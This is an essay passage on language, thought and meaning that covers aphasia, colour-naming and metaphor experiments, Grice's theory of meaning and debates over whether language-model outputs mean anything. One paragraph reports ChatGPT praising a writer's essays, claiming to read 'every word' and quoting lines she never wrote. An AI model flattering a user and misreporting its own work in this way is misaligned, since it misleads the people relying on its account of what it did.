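A better objection is that the patients had language for decades before they lost it, and may have learned to reason with its help. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that separate mechanisms in an adult brain don't show that language and thought developed separately. There is some evidence that words help children learn. For example, calling a bigger object "daddy" and a smaller one "baby" can help them solve problems about relative size. Fedorenko and colleagues respond by citing deaf children whose parents don't sign, and who may spend years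 with almost no language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about relations and causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. The delays are compatible with words helping a great deal, and Fedorenko and colleagues themselves call the evidence about such help complex and controversial.

The evidence therefore supports one part of the instrumental view, that people can have complex thoughts without words for them. It has little to do with promises, since a person can do a sum or a logic puzzle alone.

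### Good at language, good at thought

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, applied the separation to machines. They distinguished formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (understanding and using language in the world). "The soil is soaked, so water the basil twice a day" is grammatical but bad advice. A system that produced many such sentences would have formal competence without much functional competence.

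They judged in January 2023 that language models were surprisingly good at the formal kind but "spotty" at the functional kind, for which the models often needed special training or connections to other software. Developers have since provided much of both, and the models of 2026 solve many mathematical and programming problems that the models of 2023 could not. The paper's evidence is therefore too old to show that current models have mastered language but not reasoning.

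The distinction itself has lasted better. *Large Language Models* (2023) calls it useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain, and that seems right. The distinction gives a reason, beyond the ELIZA episode, not to infer sound reasoning from a fluent reply.

It is less clear whether a model needs to separate formal and functional abilities as a brain does. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that humanlike use of language could require mechanisms specialised for formal linguistic ability. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises the possibility that models would do better at functional tasks if the two abilities were as separate in them as in people. Brain scans can't settle this, because a network trained on text may be organised differently.

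### Russian blues and Pirahã numbers

Linguistic relativity is the hypothesis that the language people speak affects how they perceive or think. Its best-known recent test uses the colour blue. English speakers can call both a pale sky and a navy coat blue, but Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones.

Earlier experiments often asked people to remember colours or judge which ones were similar. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that participants might be using the colour names as a memory aid, or to guess what the experimenter wanted. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed a task that avoids both problems. Three blue squares stayed on a screen while the participant pressed a key to show which of the bottom two was identical to the one on top. There was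 a right answer and nothing to remember, and the researchers measured how long people took.

The researchers recruited 26 Russian and 24 English speakers around Boston and analysed 21 from each group, after excluding people who gave too many wrong or slow responses. At the end, each participant sorted the 20 blues into light and dark to show where they drew the boundary, and the two groups drew it in almost the same place.

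Participants did the task three times: on its own, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. The table gives average times in milliseconds for the harder comparisons, in which the wrong answer was a very similar blue.

| Second task | Russian speakers, colours across the boundary | Russian speakers, colours on the same side | English speakers, across the boundary | English speakers, same side |
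|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, the Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two colours had different Russian names, while the English speakers showed no reliable difference. Remembering a grid barely reduced the Russian speakers' advantage, but rehearsing digits removed it. On easier comparisons, neither group showed an advantage.

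Having people rehearse digits matters because researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up speaking Russian. Russian speakers in Boston differ from English speakers in many ways, and Winawer and colleagues thought the Russian speakers might have been slower overall because they had less practice with computers. But that difference can't explain why an advantage disappears when the same people rehearse numbers. Colour names seem to affect the decision as people make it, even though nobody needs them, and to have less effect when people are busy with other words. The result also suggests that years of speaking Russian had not permanently changed the Russian speakers' eyesight.

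The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The sample was small, with 42 people, and the crucial comparison between the language groups was only modestly significant (p = 0.036). The Russian speakers were also less accurate on the comparisons they made faster, with 87% correct across the boundary and 93% on the same side. They may simply have been hurrying, which leads to more mistakes, but Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses that counted against this explanation.

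Later work doesn't agree on how the effect arises. Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, had people follow moving colours. Memorising colour words reduced the category effect, but memorising eight digits did not. Their task was different, but the result suggests that only some verbal tasks interfere. Thierry and colleagues measured brain responses to light and dark blue in speakers of Greek, which also has a word for each. According to their abstract, reprinted in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*, having the two words led to greater and faster discrimination. They call the effect unconscious and preattentive, which puts the influence of words before any decision about which key to press.

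A recent computer simulation gives one possible mechanism. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares networks that learned either Russian-style or English-style colour words. The Russian-style networks represented two blues as more different than the English-style networks did (11.93 against 7.92 on the study's measure), while the two kinds of network barely differed on greens (7.08 and 7.05). Learning words can therefore produce such an effect in a simplified model of the brain, but the study doesn't establish that this happens in real brains.

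Number words may make a larger difference than colour words. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson asked a small group of Pirahã adults to match a row of objects with the same number of balloons. The adults did well when they could see the objects lined up, but made more mistakes when the experimenters hid the objects or dropped them one by one into a can. Frank and his colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of exact quantities, and that people can recognise an exact match without them. Hobbes's man who can't tell what the clock has struck has the same trouble, since the strokes are gone before he can compare them.

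Two of the researchers who conducted the Pirahã study later argued that thought doesn't require language, which is compatible with their earlier work. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that people can use language to compress the sight of nine objects into "nine", but they add that the numeral 9 would do as well, and that working with numerals doesn't engage the brain's language areas. On their account, having a symbol helps, but the symbol need not be a word.

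### Crime as a beast or a virus

None of these experiments tests whether a description changes an opinion without the reader noticing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, came closest. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in its neighbourhoods, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or prisons, and reform, such as better schools.

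Seventy-four percent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 students (3%) picked the metaphor, while most picked the statistics.

In the next experiment, 253 participants read reports that differed by a single word ("Crime is a beast/virus ravaging the city of Addison"), and the split between the beast and virus groups was 71% to 54%. In another version, 236 people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor. The two groups answered alike, so having the word in mind wasn't enough. In a fourth experiment, 178 people chose what to investigate further, and 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, against 22% of the virus group. When a fifth experiment moved the metaphor to the end of the report, the effect vanished.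 Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that the metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the sentences after it.

They call the influence covert, because few participants named the metaphor and excluding those who did made no difference to the results. But if the beast text pushed nobody towards reform and the virus text pushed nobody towards enforcement, only about 18 people in every 100 would have answered differently with the other text. The rest would have given the same answer either way, and they may well have been right when they said that the statistics had persuaded them. The experiment shows that some people's accounts left out a real influence, but it can't show whose.

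Someone might remember that the report called crime a beast and still be wrong about whether that affected her answer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested memory in a second series of experiments, published in 2013 as *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, and reported that the metaphors influenced even people who could not remember them.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no effect of the metaphor. They added a neutral version of the report ("Crime is a problem") and versions without its other figurative phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened". They ran one experiment in Dutch with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement policies. In the largest experiment,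 the averages were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version.

In the two experiments that asked people both before and after they read the report, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime has this effect. But the first question was about crime in the country's top ten cities, while the second was about a single city where crime had surged (Almere, a real city, for the Dutch participants and Addison for the Americans). People may have changed their answers because they were asked a different question.

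Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, raters had put it at 59 in the earlier research, but new raters put it at 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined data from the largest of the Steen experiments with data from a new one, for a total of 876 people. Under the new classification, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6% of the virus group. Under the old one, the same data had shown a small effect in the opposite direction.

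A result that changes direction when one answer is reclassified is hard to trust, even when there is a good reason to reclassify it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's next experiment is more convincing because it removed the disputed option. They asked 521 people to choose between more police patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group (p = 0.039).

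One can compare this with the original result using a measure of effect size called Cohen's w, which is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of participants:

w = √(χ² / N)

The effect size for the 2015 experiment is √(4.24 / 521), or about 0.09. For the first experiment in 2011, which had 455 usable answers, it is √(13.94 / 455), or about 0.18. By convention 0.1 counts as small, so the effect was small in 2011 and slightly below that threshold in 2015. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that the metaphors made more difference than political party did. But in 2015, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

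The evidence that the influence is covert also became less clear. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined three experiments, 64.6% of the 1,123 participants could recall the metaphor or a close synonym, so most had noticed the word. People who recalled it were no more likely to choose a matching policy than people who didn't. But if the metaphor changes the choices of only a few people in a hundred, even a sample this large could easily miss a difference between the two groups. The best reading of the dispute is that a metaphor can sometimes shift opinion a little, and that people's own explanations are a poor way to detect the shift.

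### Why thought can do without words and still be swayed by them

The patients with aphasia show that some complex thinking doesn't need language, but language can still mislead people who use it. The readers of the report on Addison were using language to learn about a city they knew nothing else about, so it would be strange if what they read had no effect on what they thought.

The view that language is a tool for communication even predicts framing effects like this. A writer who calls crime a virus suggests that it spreads and has a source, and a reader who accepts this will look for the source. Locke could explain this without giving up his theory, because the word has passed an idea from one person to another. The synonym experiment fits his explanation, since "virus" had no effect until somebody called crime one. Framing effects are therefore poor evidence for the constitutive view.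 The Pirahã study is better evidence, because it concerns something people find hard to do without symbols.

The same reasoning applies to a researcher who writes that a model "thinks" and says she knows what she means. She may be right, since people can have a thought clearer than their words for it. But if she adds that the verb hasn't affected her, her report isn't enough to establish that, because some of the people who credited the crime statistics were wrong about what had influenced them. We can't infer the size of any effect on her from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's study, because its participants met a metaphor once, in a paragraph about an invented city, while she has used the verb for years about systems she can test.

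## Whether saying something requires intending it

The verb "said" is disputed when applied to a language model, though a researcher wary of "thinks" might choose it as the safer word. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, what the capital of Spain is, and gets the output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". A geography teacher who gave this answer would have told somebody something true. Philosophers disagree about whether Claude has told anybody anything, and some deny that its output even has a meaning.

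### What a speaker means

Most of the dispute goes back to an analysis that the British philosopher Paul Grice published in 1957 and later refined. He wanted to know what it is for a person to mean something by an utterance. In the version with three clauses, a speaker means something if she makes the utterance intending

1. that her hearer respond in a particular way, for example by coming to believe something,
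2. that he recognise that she intends this response, and
3. that he respond in this way at least partly because he recognises it.

Grice's examples show why he wanted all three clauses. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe that the other man did it. This satisfies clause 1, but he has told the detective nothing, and his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise his intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and he doesn't mind her knowing this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought about Herod's intentions, so he has shown her that John is dead without telling her. The teacher satisfies all three clauses. Her pupil has no map in front of him, and he believes her because he can see that she wants him to and he trusts her on geography.

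Exam answers raised a problem for Grice's analysis, because a pupil who writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" doesn't expect the examiner to learn it from him. Grice therefore revised the analysis so that a speaker only has to intend her hearer to think that she believes what she says. On this version, anyone who means that Madrid is the capital of Spain intends somebody to think she believes it.

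The verb "say" can refer to what a sentence means, what a speaker means by it, or the act of asserting it. If a tired teacher says "Madrid is the capital of France" when she means Spain, her sentence is false although what she meant is true. To assert something is to put it forward as true and so become answerable for it, as Austin noticed. Someone who asks whether Madrid is the capital of Spain means something by her words but asserts nothing. A child who copies out "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to practise his handwriting has written a meaningful sentence without meaning or asserting it.

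Grice hoped to explain what sentences mean in terms of what speakers mean. He could be right about English as a whole, if its words have their meanings because generations of speakers have used them with the right intentions. The claim that each sentence needs its own intention is much stronger, and only that claim gives a reason to doubt that Claude's sentence means anything.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reduce the dispute to three claims that can't all be true:

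- What chatbots output is meaningful.
- It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Most people who use an assistant assume that its output is meaningful, so they have to give up one of the other two claims.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. Meaning is then a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke:

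M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, so M consists of pairs (e, i). Intents include informing people, asking them to do things and simply being sociable, which is a looser definition than Grice's. Each language also has a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs an expression with its standing meaning s, the part that stays constant across uses.

The teacher starts with an intent i, to inform her pupil, and chooses an expression e whose standing meaning s suits that intent. The pupil goes from e to s, then uses what he knows about her and the situation to work out i. Bender and Koller define understanding as getting from e to i, and they use a story to illustrate how hard this is to learn.

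Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen the things A and B write about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

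O can manage small talk, because those messages mostly serve to keep people company and only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. O can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means, and A would discover the deception if she survived the attack.

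According to Bender and Koller, O fails because nothing in the messages connected the words with coconuts or with what A and B wanted. Listening for longer wouldn't have helped. They compare O to a model that has seen all the Java code on GitHub but never what any program does with an input. It would be absurd to expect such a model to run a program correctly.

The story's prediction about performance now looks wrong. Bender and Koller tried the request about the bear on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants do far better with unfamiliar requests. But Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn solely by predicting text. They allow that a system could learn some meaning if its data went beyond form, for example by pairing text with photographs. They also concede that Java files often contain tests stating what a program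 should output, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial access to what the code means. Assistants such as Claude learn from people's judgements of their replies as well as from text, so O isn't a close match for them.

Researchers disagreed even about models trained only on text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, about half of whom accepted that such a model could gain more than a trivial understanding of language.

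The octopus argument is also about what O has learned, which is separate from what O's messages mean. "Cool idea, great job!" is a way of praising someone in English. When A reads it on her island, she understands the sentence correctly and is wrong only to think that somebody has praised her. Bender and Koller say instead that O's messages don't make sense but that A can make sense of them. Yet their relation C pairs expressions with standing meanings, regardless of who produced the expressions. By their own definitions, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its standing meaning in English when Claude outputs it, even if nobody means anything by it.

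### Is Claude's sentence meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) draw the more radical conclusion that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Communicating with AI*, they argue that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain kinds of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

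Hattiangadi and Schoubye first support the premise about meaning with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her word meant the animal because that is what she had in mind, even though her hearers had every reason to think she meant a cricket bat. Pronouns can be ambiguous too. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.

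Even "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is ambiguous, since there are also towns called Madrid in Iowa and New Mexico. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that no string of characters has a meaning by nature. The same string could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply. If Sita says there is something in the boot, her intention determines whether she is speaking British English, about a car, or Canadian English, about footwear. They don't think speakers can mean whatever they like, because a speaker needs some reason to expect her hearers to understand.

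For the premise about models, Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons:

- The software that cuts text into tokens does so for efficiency, so the pieces often don't match units of meaning.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells it that its numbers stand for language.
- Its training rewards correct predictions of tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about tokens.
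- Someone who explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers which train goes there and then finds words for it. A model calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks one partly at random.

These reasons are weaker than they look. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" identically whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the numbers the network starts with. Its layers then mix in information from the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how a network learns in training to represent the two uses of "racket" differently, because it has to predict words like "serve" and "fault" near one and words like "din" and "banging" near the other. The argument from training is an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. When somebody asks for Spain's capital, a good model probably gives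 "Madrid" nearly all the probability, so randomness would rarely change the answer.

Near the end of their chapter, Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a thought experiment that is harder to answer. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. Suppose its members call Lisbon "Madrid" and Portugal "Spain", and their texts happen to have the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as Claude and would also output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to the statistics of text and not to its meaning. But one could say the same about two pupils, one in each community, who learned geography entirely from books. If their books contained the same strings of letters, their brains could be alike. If both then wrote that sentence, most people would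 still say that one had written about Madrid and the other about Lisbon. The case may show only that meaning depends partly on which community a word comes from.

Anyone who holds that Claude's sentence is meaningless has to explain how a user can learn Spain's capital from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the output to the trail of an ant that happens to spell an English sentence in the sand. A reader can treat the trail as if a competent English speaker had written it, and they call the meaning she gives it "ersatz meaning". Treating a model's output the same way is often useful. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a model replies that a bat can, she will take "bat" to mean the animal because no other meaning would answer her question.

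Some philosophers think that a model's output derives its meaning from human text, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intended nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps the author's meaning only because the machine preserves her text, whereas a model composes something new. This is a good reply for advice about one woman's basil, but it is less convincing for "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which must occur in a great many of the texts that models learn from.

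### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use semantic externalism to defend the view that models' words can refer to things. Semantic externalism holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the mind of the person using it. Suppose somebody who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. Her only belief about Peano is false, but when she repeats it she is still talking about him, because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. Models also learn from what Mandelkern and Linzen call "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If that is enough, "Madrid" in Claude's sentence refers to Madrid even though Claude, like most people who know that Madrid is the capital of Spain, has never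 been there.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain what a system's words denote without appealing to the speaker's attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote a principle from the book that a system can denote whatever was the main cause of a body of information it received in training. Spain's capital is the source of most of what people have written about "Madrid", so on this principle the name denotes that city in Claude's sentence, even though there are also towns called Madrid in Iowa and New Mexico.

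Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source of the name in the training data is a famous boxer, then a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a problem for a theory on which a name always denotes the same thing. But a model's representation of a name changes with the context, so Cappelen and Dever could ask what caused the information the model is using on this occasion, and the obvious answer would be the customer's own file.

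Their other objection is that an effect doesn't usually represent its cause. The sun causes sunburn, but a sunburn doesn't refer to the sun. An externalist therefore has to explain what makes Claude's "Madrid" more like a name than a sunburn. One difference is that "Madrid" is connected to other words, and a system can use those connections to draw conclusions.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning consists mostly of its concept's connections to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent instead of paper. Something is a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this account, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a model has part of the meaning of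 "stamp" if its internal states connect stamps with payment, letters and delivery in the right way.

Piantadosi and Hill use this account to answer the octopus argument. They say that Bender and Koller assumed that reference is the key to meaning, but that "justice" is meaningful even though there is no object to point to. Text can reveal how concepts are connected because people who had those concepts wrote it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. O still lacks something, since it doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but "water" had meaning for people who didn't know that water is H₂O.

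Someone who understands "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can infer that Spain has a capital, that its government probably sits in Madrid and that a foreign ambassador to Spain probably works there. When Claude writes this sentence, the sentence has this part of its meaning to the extent that the model makes the same connections, which researchers can test.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the same connections can exist where there is no meaning. The rules for "and" let you infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer either of them from "A and B". An electrical circuit that switches on a lamp only when two switches are both on has the same structure, but it doesn't mean "and". They are right that structure alone isn't enough. They add that "and" in a model's output could mean "and" only if the phrases it joined expressed propositions, and they say they have already shown that those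 phrases don't. Piantadosi and Hill dispute that, so the reply gives them little reason to change their minds. Piantadosi and Hill, who allow reference to be part of a word's role, can also avoid the problem by adding the externalist's point. A model's "and" has a history of use among English speakers, which the circuit's lamp lacks. The two replies to Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore stronger together.

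### How much intention is enough

Saul Kripke, who did much to establish externalism, still thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that such an intention would have to be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to the linguistic community, since many speakers couldn't describe having it. They say they know of no clear argument either way about whether models can have an intention this slight.

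Young children give us an independent reason to look for something weaker than Grice's three clauses. A toddler who says "dog" when she sees one may not intend her father to recognise anything about her mind. If she still means something, meaning must require less than Grice's full analysis. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that children can be competent speakers without any concept of meaning or convention, so they require only implicit intentions. On their account, a speaker implicitly intends to communicate a thought if having that thought explains what she says.

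Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two things people might mean by intention: that words come from an internal representation of their meaning, or that a system plans what it will achieve by producing them. They believe that models have the first kind of intention wherever they have conceptual roles, and that they probably also do some implicit planning.

Stone and Stojnić are more doubtful. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible replies according to what human raters preferred. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that express a particular proposition. For instance, it might score replies higher for containing the word "yes". A user who asks whether Spain's capital is Madrid or Barcelona, and says she thinks it's Barcelona, might then get the reply "Yes, it's Madrid". The scores also reflect what raters liked,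 not what the present user believes. Stone and Stojnić can't see what it would even mean for such a scoring system to require that a reply work by getting the user to recognise an intention.

This is a good reason not to assume that models satisfy Grice's analysis, but it describes what training rewards, and the network might have learned to do more. Suppose some state inside Claude represents Madrid as Spain's capital and leads to the sentence because the user has asked for the capital. That would come close to an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. Experiments are needed to find out whether such states exist, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models can't plausibly have the right intentions is stronger than their definition allows. But the state would not satisfy Grice's clauses 2 and 3, which require the speaker to have intentions about the hearer's recognition.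 So Claude could mean that Madrid is the capital by the standard the toddler meets, but not by Grice's.

### Meaning without intention

Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots' output is meaningful even though chatbots probably lack communicative intentions. Their main evidence that meaningful output doesn't require such intentions is what happens when people make mistakes.

A doctor types "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind his child about a school test, but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. She is wrong about what the doctor meant, but she can fairly say that she did what the message said. Or suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. Her answer is false, and she loses the point. If "rats" had no meaning because she didn't intend to say it, her answer could not be false.

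Stone and Stojnić explain such slips by how people produce speech. A speaker's concept activates several related words in her memory, and occasionally the wrong one is selected. Whatever she intended, she has said the selected word, and it has its ordinary meaning because of its history in the language. They argue that language models also select words, through representations that training has connected to human usage. An ant doesn't select English words, so its trail is not a sentence even if it looks like one.

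Stone and Stojnić also deny that intentions determine what pronouns refer to. Consider "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Thatcher is the only woman mentioned, so it should be obvious whom the speaker has in mind. Yet people find the sentence odd and think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. According to Stone and Stojnić, a rule of English makes "her" refer to the person in the same grammatical position in the first half, even when the speaker clearly intends someone else. Many sentences do allow two readings, however. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" could be Phil, if Liz is retaliating, or Stanley, if she is joining in. Something must still determine which structure the speaker produced, and for people an intention is a natural candidate. For a model, Stone and Stojnić need the process that produces the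 sentence to determine the structure. This is possible, but it needs evidence from inside the network.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could also object that the doctor and the contestant both meant to speak English. Their mistakes show that a word's meaning can differ from what the speaker intended, but not that a sentence can have a meaning when nobody intended anything. Stone and Stojnić's chess computer is a better example, because its outputs count as chess moves although it isn't intentionally following the rules. One might reply that they count only because people built the machine to play chess and sit down to play against it. But people also built Claude to produce English, and its users read its output as English. So if meaning requires somebody to intend the words to be English, the people who build and use Claude may already meet that requirement, whereas nobody meets it for the ant.

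Stone and Stojnić also have a practical argument. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them and claimed to be reading "every word", but it quoted lines she had not written. To call these replies false, we have to take them as meaning something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the replies are false only on the meaning readers give them. That works, but then every complaint about an assistant's accuracy has to be about what a reader would take its words to mean. The quiz answer is a stronger argument, because the word plainly has a public meaning that its speaker didn't intend.

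### The same six words from three sources

Suppose a user asks a question and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears on her screen. The sentence may have come from a hidden human typist, from a simple program that copied it from an encyclopedia, or from Claude. Stone and Stojnić use a similar comparison to argue that the words mean the same thing in each case. Unlike the program, the typist has also told her something. The encyclopedia's writer did assert the sentence that the program copied. The table shows what different theories imply about Claude. Some entries are inferences, because the theorists mostly discuss other examples.

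| Theory | Does the sentence have a meaning? | Does anyone mean it? | Does anyone assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Yes by their definitions, though they credit the reader with making sense of it | No | No |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, readers give it an ersatz meaning | No | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if Claude's words inherit their reference from the community | Left open | Left open |
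| Cappelen and Dever, 2021 | Yes, through the causes of the training data | Not settled by a theory of what names denote | Not settled |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes, as far as the model makes the right connections | Claude does, in a weak sense | Not addressed |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | Left open, with reasons for doubt | Left open |
| Cappelen and Dever's later book, which credits models with minds | Yes | Claude does | Claude does |

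Meaningful output therefore doesn't prove that there is a speaker. The woman with the basil can understand the advice and act on it, but this doesn't show that anybody advised her. Even if somebody convinced her that the assistant wasn't a speaker, because nothing inside it meant anything, that wouldn't give her a reason to think the advice was gibberish or wrong.

If Claude isn't a speaker, it doesn't follow that Anthropic is speaking through it. A railway company can announce a delay on a station display without any employee typing the message, because the display's designers decided what it should report and in what words. Winograd and Flores thought that all computers passed on their builders' commitments in this way. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody who designs a chatbot decides that a particular sentence should express a particular fact. When Claude outputs "Madrid is the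 capital of Spain", Anthropic may be responsible for the output, as a manufacturer is for its products, without having meant that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

An assertion also needs somebody who is accountable for it. If Claude had output "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" and the user had objected, it would probably have printed an apology and a correction. Stone and Stojnić take such retractions as evidence that the output follows the rules of conversation, which supports their claim that the sentences are meaningful. Under those rules, an honest speaker also has obligations to someone she has misled, and printing the right apology might not be enough to give Claude such obligations.

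## Whether speaking requires a body, a community and something at stake

If the neighbour forgets to water the basil on Friday, he may feel embarrassed, and the woman may not ask him again. If an assistant gives her bad advice, it can print an apology, but it doesn't have to face her. Several critics think this difference matters more than whether the assistant has intentions. They hold that speaking is something living people do together, and that a language model lacks most of what this requires.

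### Language as something people do

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, attribute two assumptions to those who credit models with language. Language completeness is the assumption that a language such as English is a complete and stable thing, which engineers can extract from the traces people leave. Data completeness is the assumption that a dataset can contain everything essential about the language. Birhane and McGann reject both because people gesture, hesitate, change their tone and leave things unsaid, little of which gets into writing, and because English changes as people use it. They compare English to a river, since water taken out of a river is no longer the river, however much is taken.

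They are surely right that no dataset contains all of English, but children learn to speak English without hearing all of it. One can also claim that a model converses well without claiming that it has captured a whole language. So their argument depends on what they say a speaker needs and a model lacks.

Here they draw on enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that treats a mind as the activity of a living being in its surroundings. A living body is always breaking down and has to act to keep going. A hungry animal looks for food, but the search uses energy and makes it hungry again. Enactivists describe conversation similarly: a remark eases some strain between people who are doing something together, but leaves a new one for somebody to deal with. When the woman asks her neighbour to water the basil, she settles who will do it and leaves him wondering how much water it needs.

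Birhane and McGann conclude that a speaker needs embodiment, participation and precarity. A speaker's body gives her needs to talk about, and experiences to draw on when words fail, as when she pushes a finger into the soil to show someone what she means by "damp". Participation means that she and the people she talks to keep adjusting to each other, and that she both learns the language and helps to change it. Precarity means that she has something to lose in the exchange, such as her job or reputation. By this standard, playing with a baby who can't yet talk is closer to a minimal case of language than producing a grammatical sentence without a body.

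Some of Birhane and McGann's evidence concerns how models perform. They cite research that found that someone requests clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation, and they ask how often a model has done so. Other researchers had ChatGPT generate 1,008 jokes, and over 90% were the same 25. Birhane and McGann also compare a model to a video game that creates new ground whichever way the player walks. The player never reaches the edge of the world, but a tree blurs up close because the game has no more detail. In the same way, a model asked for more detail will produce more text, and some of it will be invented.

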